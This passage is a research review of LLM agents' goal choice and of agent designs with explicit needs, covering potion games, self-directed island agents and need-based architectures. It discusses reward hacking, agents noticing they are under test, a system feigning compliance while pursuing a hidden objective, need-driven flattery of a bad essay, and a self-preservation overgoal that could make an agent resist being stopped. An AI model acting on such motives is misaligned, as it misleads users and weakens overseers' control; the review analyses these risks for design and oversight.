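| Spread of test scores (standard deviation, in points) | 32 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 10 |

The variety row gives the average entropy of the choices, converted into a number of potions. A player who divided the rounds equally among all six potions would score 6, and one who always chose the same potion would score 1.

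GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept using it. In about half of its runs it succeeded in every free round, so it must have known a recipe before those rounds began. It could have found that recipe by luck, because practice gives two tries at each potion, and guessing has almost a 60% chance of finding at least one recipe. GPT-5's test score of 22% is only slightly higher than a player would get from knowing the recipe for one potion in six. A learner guided by learning progress would have moved on to another potion.

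Molinaro and colleagues call this "reward hacking", meaning that the model exploits a known solution for positive feedback. The label seems a little harsh, since the prompt described a game about creating potions and GPT-5 created many of them.

Claude chose easy potions in almost exactly the same proportion as people did, but only by coincidence. Its favourite was always the first potion in the list, which was easy in some versions of the game and hard in others. In at least half of its runs, it never succeeded in a free round. Even with a four-ingredient potion, random guessing would fail in all 144 free rounds in only about one run in 450, so Claude must have kept trying recipes that had already failed.

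Gemini behaved most like people. It chose easy potions and repeated itself about as often as they did, and it sometimes rotated through all six potions, as many students did to rehearse the recipes. But nearly every run of Gemini learned all six recipes, while some students learned everything and others very little. A researcher who used 50 copies of Gemini in place of 50 students would miss most of the differences between people.

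These results suggest that the models don't simply imitate people. The strongest evidence is from Centaur, which was trained to reproduce human choices but still learned hardly more than one recipe. Its training data may have included few examples of people choosing their own goals, since most psychology experiments set the goal for participants. Centaur also often gave invalid answers, so the researchers had to ask again.

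### Attempts to make the models more human-like

Molinaro and colleagues then asked three of the models to reason step by step before each choice. GPT-5 became even more repetitive, with a success rate of 99% and a variety score of 1.0. Qwen3 became less repetitive, and its test score rose from 19% to 38%. Gemini became less repetitive than people, repeating its last potion in 30% of rounds.

The researchers also told the same three models to respond like a university student taking part in a study for course credit. GPT-5 and Qwen3 hardly changed. Gemini rotated through the full set of potions about ten times per run, compared with twice for real students.

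Changing the story affected how well Claude pursued its goal much more than how it chose one. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves, Claude's success rate rose from 7% to 45%, but it still repeated its last goal in 96% of rounds. With invented words instead of potions, its success rate was 17%.

To check whether the text format had affected the choices, the researchers had the newer GPT-5.4 play on a website like the one the students had used. It chose easy potions in 93% of rounds and often repeated the same recipe whether or not it worked. Its typical run had no successes. Trouble operating the website may have contributed to these results, but there was no evidence that a more realistic format makes the choices more human.

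A second game tested how long players stick with a goal. Eleanor Holton and colleagues had designed it for an earlier study. Players fill nets with crab, octopus or fish, and lose the contents of the current net if they switch to another animal. People tend to switch too late. On a scale where an ideal player scores 0 and higher scores mean more stubbornness, they averaged 3.2. The models, with 40 runs each, varied widely:

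- Gemini scored 2.5 and Qwen3 scored 2.7, both close to people.
- GPT-5 was more stubborn, at 4.6.
- Centaur switched too early, at −1.7.
- Claude switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each.

Claude's preference for the first item in a list can't explain this, because the order changed every round. Gemini's resemblance to people could come from training on the original study's published data. The prompt for this game also included an instruction to score as many points as possible, so the game measured commitment under a set goal.

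### Agents with a memory and no task

The alchemy game offered six goals to choose from. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) offered none and told each agent that it had no task and could do what it wanted. An agent could store notes in a memory and send messages to a human operator, but couldn't run code. Each time an agent finished a reply, the program started it again with its earlier messages, for ten cycles in all.

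Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Ran experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Developed a philosophy of its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

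One o3 agent invented a search algorithm based on ants, in which "negative pheromones" mark bad routes. It wrote the program and found four bugs by reasoning through the code without running it. A Gemini agent predicted its first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and planned a better experiment. An Opus agent began with the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced, then moved on to theories of consciousness. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue beyond its session.

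Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation. That may account for the topics, but not for why GPT-5 always started a project and Opus always turned to philosophy, since both models learned from such text. Later training seems more likely to explain that difference.

Szeider ran each model only three times, though, and set the models to produce nearly the same output for the same input. GPT-5's three runs may therefore provide little more evidence than one. But Grok followed a different pattern each time with the same setting, so the setting doesn't guarantee consistency.

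Szeider's prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and explained that it existed in cycles, ending each one with a private note to itself. This strange situation is an obvious subject for an agent that has just read about it and can do nothing but write. The same models might have written less about their own nature if they had been given something else to work with.

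### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island, each alone for 30 hours. The island had raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent read the positions of these objects as text and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. Every hour the researchers reset the island and cleared the conversation, but kept the agent's memory files. They started each session with the word "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to go on doing whatever it wanted.

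The agents were busy most of the time. Eight reached the Spire, the highest point on the island. One spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop, and bowled the rock at ten cubes arranged as pins. Another laid out a new picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier pictures to avoid repeats. A third cancelled its record of 50 juggling catches after realizing that the cube had never really been in the air, then tried again under stricter rules.

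Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four marks of play: rules the player invents, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that serve no further purpose. They don't claim that the agents enjoyed it.

The activities had useful results. The researchers later gave the agents one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 new agents with empty memories. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the new ones. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. Six agents had discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known.

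These skills depended on the memory files. One agent's files noted that throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this, the agent's average fell from six towers to two.

False beliefs lasted in the same way. The agent that made a new picture every session recorded that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never set foot on a platform in 30 hours. As in Dweck's theory, its stored belief shaped which goals it pursued.

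The prompt described the agents as naturally curious and easily bored, but this description does not seem to explain their play. When Cloos and colleagues removed it and shortened the other instructions for five more agents, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the full description to five agents based on GPT-5.5 and five based on Kimi K2.6, and both groups did much less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and as a group they spent more of their time resting or tidying their files.

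So Opus played even without the description, and the other models played less than Opus even with it. This is some of the best evidence that training matters more than the prompt, but each model ran inside its own company's coding program, with different instructions. The shortened prompt also left some hints in place. Agents still received an automatic message asking them to continue, and a memory file with an invitation to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them. That file may partly explain the agents' interest in experiments.

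Agents may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In early trials, some worked out that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it was testing. The researchers then blocked the agents' access to the surrounding files, which had given them clues.

Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't fully explain the behaviour, because the island was new to the agents and they learned from it. This argument is stronger for techniques than for goals. The agents had to discover how to throw the rock, but people already write about bowling, basketball, constellations and memorials. An agent that bowls a rock at cubes has adapted a familiar game to new materials, much as Davidson's players recombined familiar parts when they invented games.

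### An instruction that outweighed survival

In *TerraLingua* (2026), a change to the motivational part of the prompt drastically shortened how long a population survived, whereas on the island the description of the agent's character made little difference. The study put 20 agents, all based on the same 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on a grid of 2,500 squares with scarce food. Agents lost energy at every step and died when it ran out or after 100 steps. They could reproduce, take energy from each other or give it away, and leave text "artifacts" such as notes for others to read and edit.

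The researchers tested eight versions of this world, with five runs each and a limit of 3,000 steps. Three versions differed only in motivation:

| Motivation in the prompt | Average survival of the population | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the physical rules | 1,590 steps | 2.3 |
| Minimal guidance | 1,671 steps | 5.3 |
| Encouragement to be creative | 108 steps | 9.6 |

Members of the creative populations wrote a great deal, rarely looked for food and hardly ever reproduced. Since no agent could live longer than 100 steps, these populations barely outlasted their founders. The agents neglected food even though the program showed each of them its remaining energy and lifetime at every step. In a model with standing needs, hunger would have grown until it outranked writing, but here the encouragement to create seems to have outweighed the need for food.

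The agents with no motivational instructions are harder to explain. Their populations lasted about 15 times as long. The model may have its own tendency to survive, but the prompt may also have suggested that goal by including the agent's energy level and listing reproduction among the possible actions. Selection could contribute too, since agents passed on their personality traits to their offspring with small changes. Traits that favoured reproduction would spread even if no agent had survival as a goal.

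The result also comes from a single, fairly small model. A larger one might have balanced creativity with eating, as most people would if someone encouraged them to be creative.

### Asking models how motivated they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models tended to give high ratings to coding tasks and low ones to repetitive tasks, such as counting to a billion. When the researchers asked again, the two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88.

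The ratings also predicted behaviour to some extent. In separate sessions, the researchers offered a model two tasks and had it carry out the one it chose. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher on average than the other. Ratings given before a task correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work, as judged by another language model, and at 0.18 with its length.

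Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they have motivation. The link between the ratings and the models' choices supports this, at least in the sense that the ratings are not arbitrary. The link between the ratings and the quality of the work is weaker evidence, because differences between the tasks could produce it. A model can explain a piece of code well but can't count to a billion, so ratings that reflected only how feasible each task looked would also predict quality.

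The researchers then added a sentence or two before each task. Promising a reward of $1,000 raised the ratings but didn't reliably improve the work. Telling a model that the task was probably too hard and there was no point in trying lowered both the ratings and the quality of the work. This second message is close to an instruction to try less hard, so a model that was only following instructions would respond the same way. If the ratings measured a state that drives effort, raising them should have improved the work more consistently.

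Self-reports may reveal more about a model's training than about its present state. Szeider had each of the six models read the records of all 18 agents' runs as if they were its own history, then rate how much conscious experience each agent had on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5 gave its own runs an average of 1.0, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave those runs an average of 7.3. Both rated the same records, so the disagreement came from the model doing the rating.

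### What would count as a need

A need could explain almost any one of these behaviours taken alone. GPT-5 brewed the same potion over and over, as an agent would if it wanted competence, in the sense of performing well, and never had enough of it. Opus 4.7 behaved more as if it wanted to grow. But training that rewards success could also explain GPT-5's behaviour, and training on long, varied tasks could explain Opus 4.7's. To show that an agent has a need, researchers would have to find that its preferences change as it satisfies or neglects that need.

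Only a few of the results bear on this. Before Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly resets, their agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing. In Psi theory, the tanks for certainty and competence would drain during such a loop, and the agent would become restless. Clearing the conversation helped the agents become active again, even though their memory files still listed everything they had achieved. This suggests they had stopped because the conversation had grown too long, not because they had done enough.

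The agent that drew a new picture each session looks more like it has a need for novelty, since it didn't return to subjects it had already drawn. But it avoided repeats by consulting a list, which a person would also do if they had only promised to draw something different every day.

Nahum's rating scale could provide a simple test of whether a model has something like a need with a set point. A researcher could give the model 20 coding tasks in a row and ask after each one how motivated it was to do another. If it has such a need, its ratings should fall and it should start choosing other kinds of tasks. The ratings should recover after a break.

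A stronger test would use the agents' memory files. The underlying model doesn't change during a run, so any record of how well the agent has satisfied a need has to be in the text it reads. Cloos and colleagues have already removed a skill by editing that text, and they could also add a false record that the agent had spent the past ten hours building towers. An agent with a need for variety should then do something else, whereas one that mainly continues the patterns in its text, as the models in *BioBlue* may have done, should build another tower.

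To separate the effects of imitation from those of later training, researchers could put the same model on the island twice, once after it had learned to predict text and once after its training as an assistant. The first version might be hard to keep on track, but any goals that appeared in both would probably come from human writing. The studies here used only finished models, so they can show that models differ but not which stage of training caused the differences.

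## Language-model agents given explicit needs

Some researchers write a list of needs, connect it to a language model and let the resulting agent decide what to do about them, without first finding out whether the model has needs of its own. This design also gives the agent a source of new goals, which older designs mostly lacked. None of the papers selected for *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* explains how an agent comes up with candidate desires. A language model can suggest them because it was trained on a lot of text about what people do when they are hungry, lonely or bored.

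*Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023), an early example, gave simulated characters needs such as hunger, health and energy, and the characters adapted their daily activities to these needs. Later designs have longer lists of needs and differ in how much of the ranking they leave to the language model.

### D2A: a day in a locked house

*Simulating Human-Like Daily Activities with Desire-Driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces D2A, an agent that acts in a text-only world. A separate program, also based on a language model, describes what happens after each action. The agent plays Alice, who is locked in a four-room house. She has 11 needs, which the researchers call desires: hunger, thirst, sleep, cleanliness, comfort, health, safety, social connection, joy, passion (being motivated, as opposed to lazy) and spiritual satisfaction. For a second setting, a party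 in Central Park, they added recognition, control and superiority.

Each need has a level from 0 to 10 and a target. Alice's personality sets the target and how fast the level falls. If she is "extremely sociable", her target for social connection is 9 and the level falls by about two points an hour. If she is "slightly sociable", her target is 7 and the level falls by half a point an hour. Bach similarly describes extraversion as a fast-draining tank.

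At each step, the agent goes through this cycle:

1. The program lowers some of the levels.
2. The language model turns each level into words, such as "completely isolated" for a very low level of social connection.
3. It suggests three activities that might help.
4. It imagines how Alice would feel after each one.
5. It picks the activity with the best imagined result.
6. Once the activity is over, it chooses a new level for each need. A further prompt asks whether each change is reasonable, and the model reconsiders if not.

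The language model therefore both generates and ranks the goals. No formula adds up the needs, and the targets influence the choice only through phrases such as "extremely sociable" in Alice's profile.

One morning, Alice could have breakfast, take a shower or meditate. She had breakfast, showered and then phoned her best friend Emma. The description of the house mentions phone numbers for only two friends, Bob and Carol, so the model seems to have invented Emma. The call still improved Alice's social connection.

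Wang and colleagues compared D2A with three other agents. ReAct reasons before each action, LLMob plans around a character's habits, and BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks in order of priority. All four used the language model Llama 3.1 70B, and each ran 15 times. GPT-4o then judged which of two activity sequences looked more human, 100 times for each pair of agents. It chose D2A's in 85% of comparisons with ReAct, 72% with LLMob and 66% with BabyAGI. The researchers also asked people to judge 19 of the pairs of sequences. GPT-4o made the same choice as the majority in all 11 pairs where more than three-quarters of the people agreed.

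This is good evidence that D2A's days look more believable, but the changing levels may not be the reason. D2A's prompt listed all 11 needs and asked for activities that were "reasonable and varied", while some of the other agents kept eating or repeating their habits. A useful control would be D2A with the same prompts but randomly shuffled levels. If its days looked just as human, the advantage would come from the list of needs rather than the levels.

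Wang and colleagues also measured dissatisfaction, the total amount by which needs fall below their targets. When the levels started at random, D2A reduced dissatisfaction more than the other agents over eight steps, but only D2A could see the levels, which gave it an advantage. When every need started at 5, its lead mostly disappeared, and three people choosing activities for Alice did better than all the agents. Wang and colleagues write in one place that these people could see the levels, and in another that they saw only a description of the house. If they saw only the description, an ordinary morning routine met Alice's needs better than an agent that tracked them.

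The researchers also tried removing or changing parts of D2A. It met its needs more slowly without the verbal descriptions and faster when it considered five activities at a time. Adding a plan for the next few hours made it slightly worse, perhaps because it kept to the plan while its needs changed. D2A normally chooses its activity afresh at every step, so it has nothing like the selection threshold that makes a Psi agent less likely to switch goals.

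### A chat agent with target bands

In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Anna Mikeda and Ben Goertzel propose needs for an agent without a body. These include competence, certainty, affiliation, affinity (rapport with a particular user), legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits), nurturing and aesthetic coherence. The agent tries to keep each need within a target band, so it shouldn't comfort someone indefinitely. Mikeda and Goertzel present a design without an experiment and state that they haven't built a complete system.

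The design combines two earlier ones. OpenPsi, a descendant of Psi theory, provides the needs, urges and modulators. MetaMo limits how quickly the agent's motivation can change and adds two "overgoals": individuation, which favours self-preservation and a stable identity, and transcendence, which favours exploration and growth.

Mikeda and Goertzel illustrate the cycle with a meditation guide whose student arrives in distress:

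1. The agent picks out the signs of distress and recalls recent sessions.
2. It estimates its needs. The gaps in nurturing, affinity and competence have grown.
3. These gaps change its modulators. Arousal rises, and its attention shifts towards the student.
4. It labels the resulting state "concern".
5. It interprets the situation in light of that state, as distress and a chance to connect.
6. It lists possible types of action, such as empathising, guiding the student's breathing or staying silent. These come from stored patterns, memory, logical inference and a language model.
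7. It scores them in two ways. A quick method favours empathising, a slower one favours empathising and then guiding the breathing, and the second option wins.
8. It carries out the action, and only now chooses its words.
9. It compares the effect on its needs with what it expected. The student responds well, so the agent becomes more likely to do the same in similar situations.
10. It moves part of the way from its old motivational state to the new one, which prevents sudden changes.

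The slower method scores an action $a$ as

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \Big(\prod_j C_{ij}(a)\Big)^{1/p_i} \prod_k \big(1 - D_{ik}(a)\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of goal $i$, the $C_{ij}$ are the $p_i$ considerations in the action's favour, and the $D_{ik}$ are the objections to it. The formula takes the geometric mean of the considerations, so a high score on one can't offset a score of 0 on another. Scores of 1 and 0, for example, have an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.

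Suppose the student asks for a breath-holding exercise that has calmed her quickly before but once made her faint. The agent's other option is gentle breathing. Nurturing and competence each have a weight of 0.4, and legitimacy has a weight of 0.2. The risk of fainting is an objection of strength 0.95, so it multiplies whatever it applies to by 0.05.

| | Nurturing | Competence | Legitimacy | Score before the objection | Score after it |
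|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breath-holding | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | **0.82** | 0.04 |
| Gentle breathing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | **0.66** |

One strong objection has vetoed an action that would otherwise have won.

But this only works if the objection counts against all three goals, and in the formula each objection belongs to one goal. If the risk of fainting counts only against legitimacy, it removes only that goal's small contribution, and breath-holding still wins with a score of about 0.73. A designer who wants safety objections to act as vetoes would have to attach them to every goal or remove unsafe actions before scoring.

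The veto also weakens when the agent is in a hurry. The quick method's share of the decision is

$$\lambda = \sigma(\alpha \cdot \text{urgency} + \beta \cdot \text{arousal} - \gamma \cdot \text{need for careful thought})$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Suppose the three coefficients are 1, urgency is 0.9, arousal is 0.8 and the need for careful thought is 0.2. The quick method then gets 82% of the say. Mikeda and Goertzel describe objections as part of the slower method. If the quick one prefers breath-holding by 0.7 to 0.3, breath-holding wins by about 0.58 to 0.42, although the slower method has almost ruled it out. The agent is therefore most likely to override a safety objection when a user is in crisis.

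A smaller problem is that the result depends on how the designer counts objections. One objection of strength 0.3 leaves 70% of a goal's contribution. If the designer lists the same objection twice in different words, only 49% remains. The geometric mean prevents this for considerations, but nothing prevents it for objections.

### A household agent with values

A hungry agent in a messy room has to decide whether to eat or clean first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Values and Behavior* that signals such as hunger can't settle such questions in general, because they are reactive and offer no basis for choosing between long-term aims such as achievement and pleasure.

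Their agent, ValuePlanner, has seven values instead, adapted from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values:

- Physical security, which covers food, rest and comfort.
- Environmental security, meaning a safe and orderly home.
- Pleasure.
- Stimulation.
- Achievement.
- Stewardship, or looking after the home and the things in it.
- Enrichment, or making everyday activities more meaningful, for example by tidying up before sitting down to read.

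Zhang and colleagues dropped power, tradition and universalism and made benevolence part of stewardship because the agent lives alone. This leaves the agent with nothing like a need for affiliation.

The agent's personality is a set of fixed weights, and it tries to maximise

$$\Delta V = \sum_t \sum_i w_i\,\Delta V_{i,t}$$

where $\Delta V_{i,t}$ is how much step $t$ adds to value $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that value. Suppose a video game adds 5 to pleasure and cleaning the kitchen adds 6 to stewardship. An agent with weights of 0.8 for pleasure and 0.2 for stewardship scores the game 4.0 and the cleaning 1.2, so it plays. With the weights reversed, the scores are 1.0 and 4.8, so it cleans.

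ValuePlanner's weights settle the conflict, but this isn't an advantage of values over needs, because CLARION and the Psi agents also weigh non-bodily needs and so can rank achievement against company. ValuePlanner has no set point, so more achievement always counts for something, although repeating the same action counts for less each time. This suits a pianist who always wants a harder piece, but it loses the main safety argument for giving an agent needs it can satisfy.

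The agent still depends on something like needs. With the same "Achiever" weights, it slept first when it was exhausted and pursued achievement sooner when it was rested. Since the weights were fixed, sleep must have been worth more to the agent when it was tired, which is what the gap in a need represents. *Towards Humanoid* describes a more natural division, in which an agent's stored values guide its long-term behaviour and its basic needs guide single actions. *Who and Where Am I?* (2026) extends this kind of design to a simulated humanoid body and links values to beliefs, desires and intentions.

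In ValuePlanner, GPT-4.1 proposes a list of candidate goals, each a state of the house, such as a cup with water in it. A second copy of the model reviews the list for up to four rounds to check whether a different list would yield more value. A conventional planning program then works out the actions for each goal. If the planner can't find any actions that work, the language model diagnoses the problem and revises the list.

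Zhang and colleagues ran the agent in a simulated home with 94 objects, using five personalities and two starting conditions. They compared it with D2A, ReAct, Plan-and-Solve (which makes one plan and follows it) and Reflexion (which writes itself feedback). A more recent model, GPT-5, scored the results:

| Agent | Value gain | Match between behaviour and assigned weights | Types of action used |
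|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.6 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| Reflexion | 11.5 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.8 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.9 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.1 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

ValuePlanner gained the most value, but its behaviour reflected its assigned personality no better than ReAct's did. Its advantage may come mostly from doing a wider range of things, since value gain per type of action is between 1.0 and 1.2 for all five agents.

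The comparison also tests ways of planning rather than values against needs, because Zhang and colleagues gave every agent, including D2A, the same seven values. Most of ValuePlanner's advantage over D2A seems to come from the critic. Without it, ValuePlanner gained 12.4, about the same as D2A. Two rounds of criticism raised the gain to 14.6, and four rounds raised it to 17.1. A version that didn't revise its list during the day gained 18.3, although its actions failed slightly more often.

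All these gains depend on a language model's judgement of what an activity is worth. In a check with 13 people, preferences between pairs of days correlated strongly with the model's scores. People who watched the agent could also guess its values better than chance.

### Is a need in a prompt a need?

Mikeda and Goertzel object that D2A's desires are "text-prompted rather than grounded in persistent need deficits". *DeepThought* (2023) argues more generally that a language model is essentially stateless, starting each conversation with nothing in its context, and that agency requires internal states.

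The criticism fits some systems better than D2A. *POSIM* (2026) simulates people on social media. At every step, a language model writes each user's motivations afresh and labels their intensity from "very low" to "very high", so a user's curiosity falls after she has read the news only if the model gives it a lower label. D2A instead stores numbers that persist from one step to the next, fall over time and change after events.

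*Emotional Cognitive Modeling Framework with Desire-Driven Objective Optimization for LLM-empowered Agent* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) simulates delivery riders, each with a stored income, stamina level and social rank. When a rider's emotion changes, the program checks all three and rewrites the objective in the language model's prompt. A rider who was working for money may then put her health first. Since only a change of emotion triggers the check, a rider whose stamina drained slowly might never revise her objective.

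| Design | Where the level of a need is | What changes it | What ranks the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| *POSIM* | In text, written anew at each step | The language model | The language model's intensity labels |
| D2A | In a stored number | Decay, and the language model's judgement of events | The language model |
| Ma and colleagues' riders | In stored income, stamina and rank | Events in the simulation | The language model, following a rewritten objective |
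| Mikeda and Goertzel's design | In a stored number | A new estimate at each turn, and the results of actions | A formula |

A need can be stored as a sentence or a number, as long as the agent's actions can change it. If a fixed prompt tells an agent that it is lonely, dinner with a friend won't change that, so the agent doesn't have a need that it could satisfy. If a program rewrites the sentence after each dinner, the sentence functions like a number in a file. It matters more which part of the system determines whether the need has been met. In D2A, the language model does this and also chooses the activity, which is how a call to an invented friend could count as company. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (Kolonin and Krykov, 2026) proposes making needs part of the state from which an agent learns, so that it discovers from experience what satisfies them.

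The closest direct comparison of the two approaches concerns personality. In *Towards Human-Like Interaction*, Haotian Lan gave a language model the same personalities either through a description in the prompt or through a separate module that stores and updates psychological states. Both versions were tested on 16 social dilemmas with each of four personalities, and they chose the same basic action in 62 of the 64 cases. The version with the module gave replies that were 68% shorter, but it used about 28 times as much input text per trial.

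This is weak evidence that storage adds little besides overhead, because the test could hardly have found a difference. The situation mostly determined the broad actions, whatever the personality, and both versions scored close to the maximum for quality. A personality also stays fixed during a single dilemma, so a prompt is enough to hold it. Needs change from hour to hour, so the advantage of storing them should appear over longer periods. In a later experiment, Lan simulated 36 days of experience and found that updating an agent's stored traits changed how responsibly it planned, beyond the effect of memory alone. A similar test for needs would compare an agent whose need levels change with one that keeps a diary but has no need levels.

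### What an overseer can see

Explicit needs give an agent's supervisors something to check. Mikeda and Goertzel's agent would record its needs, the type of action it chose and the effect it expected. If it praised a bad essay, a supervisor could look up whether its need for affiliation was unmet at the time. The supervisor couldn't tell this from the praise alone, since a kind remark can serve many purposes.

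Lan's experiments suggest that such records can reveal influences that don't show in behaviour. In all 57 matched comparisons, the module's internal scores favoured asking for clarification more strongly when the personality was more conscientious, even though the final choices were often the same.

But the records can mislead. In another experiment, Lan assigned the agent a positive, neutral or negative emotion, and the state it actually used didn't always match. An overseer who read only the assigned label would sometimes have been wrong about what was influencing the agent.

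Mikeda and Goertzel themselves raise the deeper worry that a system might learn to simulate compliance while pursuing a hidden objective. They propose keeping every level open to inspection, including the states, the actions, the agent's confidence and the limits on how it can change.

This would help against an objective that can only affect behaviour through the recorded variables, but parts of the design let an objective bypass them. A language model helps suggest the actions, and the scoring rule can only choose among those suggested. The agent also chooses its words after the action, so an action recorded as "empathise" could be a comforting sentence or a manipulative one. The records also depend on the accuracy of the estimates in them. D2A's log, for example, would have shown that Alice's need for company was being met.

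Overseers could test the records by changing them. If they set the agent's affiliation level to full, the agent should seek less approval, by about as much as the formula predicts. If its behaviour stays the same, the recorded need isn't driving that behaviour. The test could still miss a hidden objective that affects behaviour only in rare situations.

### When the user asks for something

D2A and ValuePlanner have no user to serve, so their tests can't show what happens when someone interrupts. In Mikeda and Goertzel's design, a request gets its priority only from its effect on the agent's needs. For example, a vague request for a summary of research on sleep and memory raises the research agent's need for certainty, so the agent asks a clarifying question before searching.

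In that case the need makes the agent more useful, but it won't always do so. Suppose a user asks for honest criticism of an essay, and the agent ranks its options by multiplying the gap in each need by the satisfaction it expects. Its gap in competence is 0.1 and honest criticism would bring a satisfaction of 0.9, so criticism scores 0.09. Its gap in affiliation is 0.6 and praise would bring a satisfaction of 0.5, so praise scores 0.30 and the agent praises the essay. If the agent had recently failed at a few other tasks, its gap in competence might be large enough for it to give the criticism, and the user would get a different answer to the same request.

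Individuation could cause a more serious conflict, because MetaMo uses this one overgoal for both self-preservation and respect for safety limits. A designer who strengthens the overgoal to make an agent more careful may also make the agent more resistant when a user asks it to change its role or stop.

*Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Embodied Agent-Human Adaptation* (2025) avoids the conflict by having the agent serve only the user's desires. A simulated user at home receives a vague description of a task and picks goals that fit her values. She doesn't state these goals directly, so the agent has to ask questions and infer them from her hints. An agent that serves only stated or inferred wishes still has to decide when to act without being asked.

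People's reactions may be a poor guide to whether a robot's initiative is welcome. In *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a language model plays a person whose robot sometimes acts on its own. In one example, the robot has moved a laptop to the sofa when the person wanted it on the desk. The model is prompted to minimise the person's effort and to undo the robot's action only if leaving things as they are would do harm or the person has no foreseeable use for the object. Real people also put up with small annoyances, so a robot that took every uncorrected action as a success would overestimate how welcome its initiative was.

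One reasonable arrangement would put safety limits first, then the user's request, and then the agent's own needs. The needs would determine how the agent carries out a request, such as whether it asks a question first, and what it does when nobody has asked for anything. They could not lead the agent to flatter someone who wanted criticism. A designer can impose a strict order like this on a machine, even though such an order doesn't describe people well.

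This order should have an exception for needs that the agent must meet to be able to help. A robot that keeps fetching books until its battery is empty can't finish the job. It should be able to stop and recharge, as long as it tells the user and the user can overrule it. The need for energy would then count because it serves the request, and the robot would have no reason of its own to prevent someone from switching it off.
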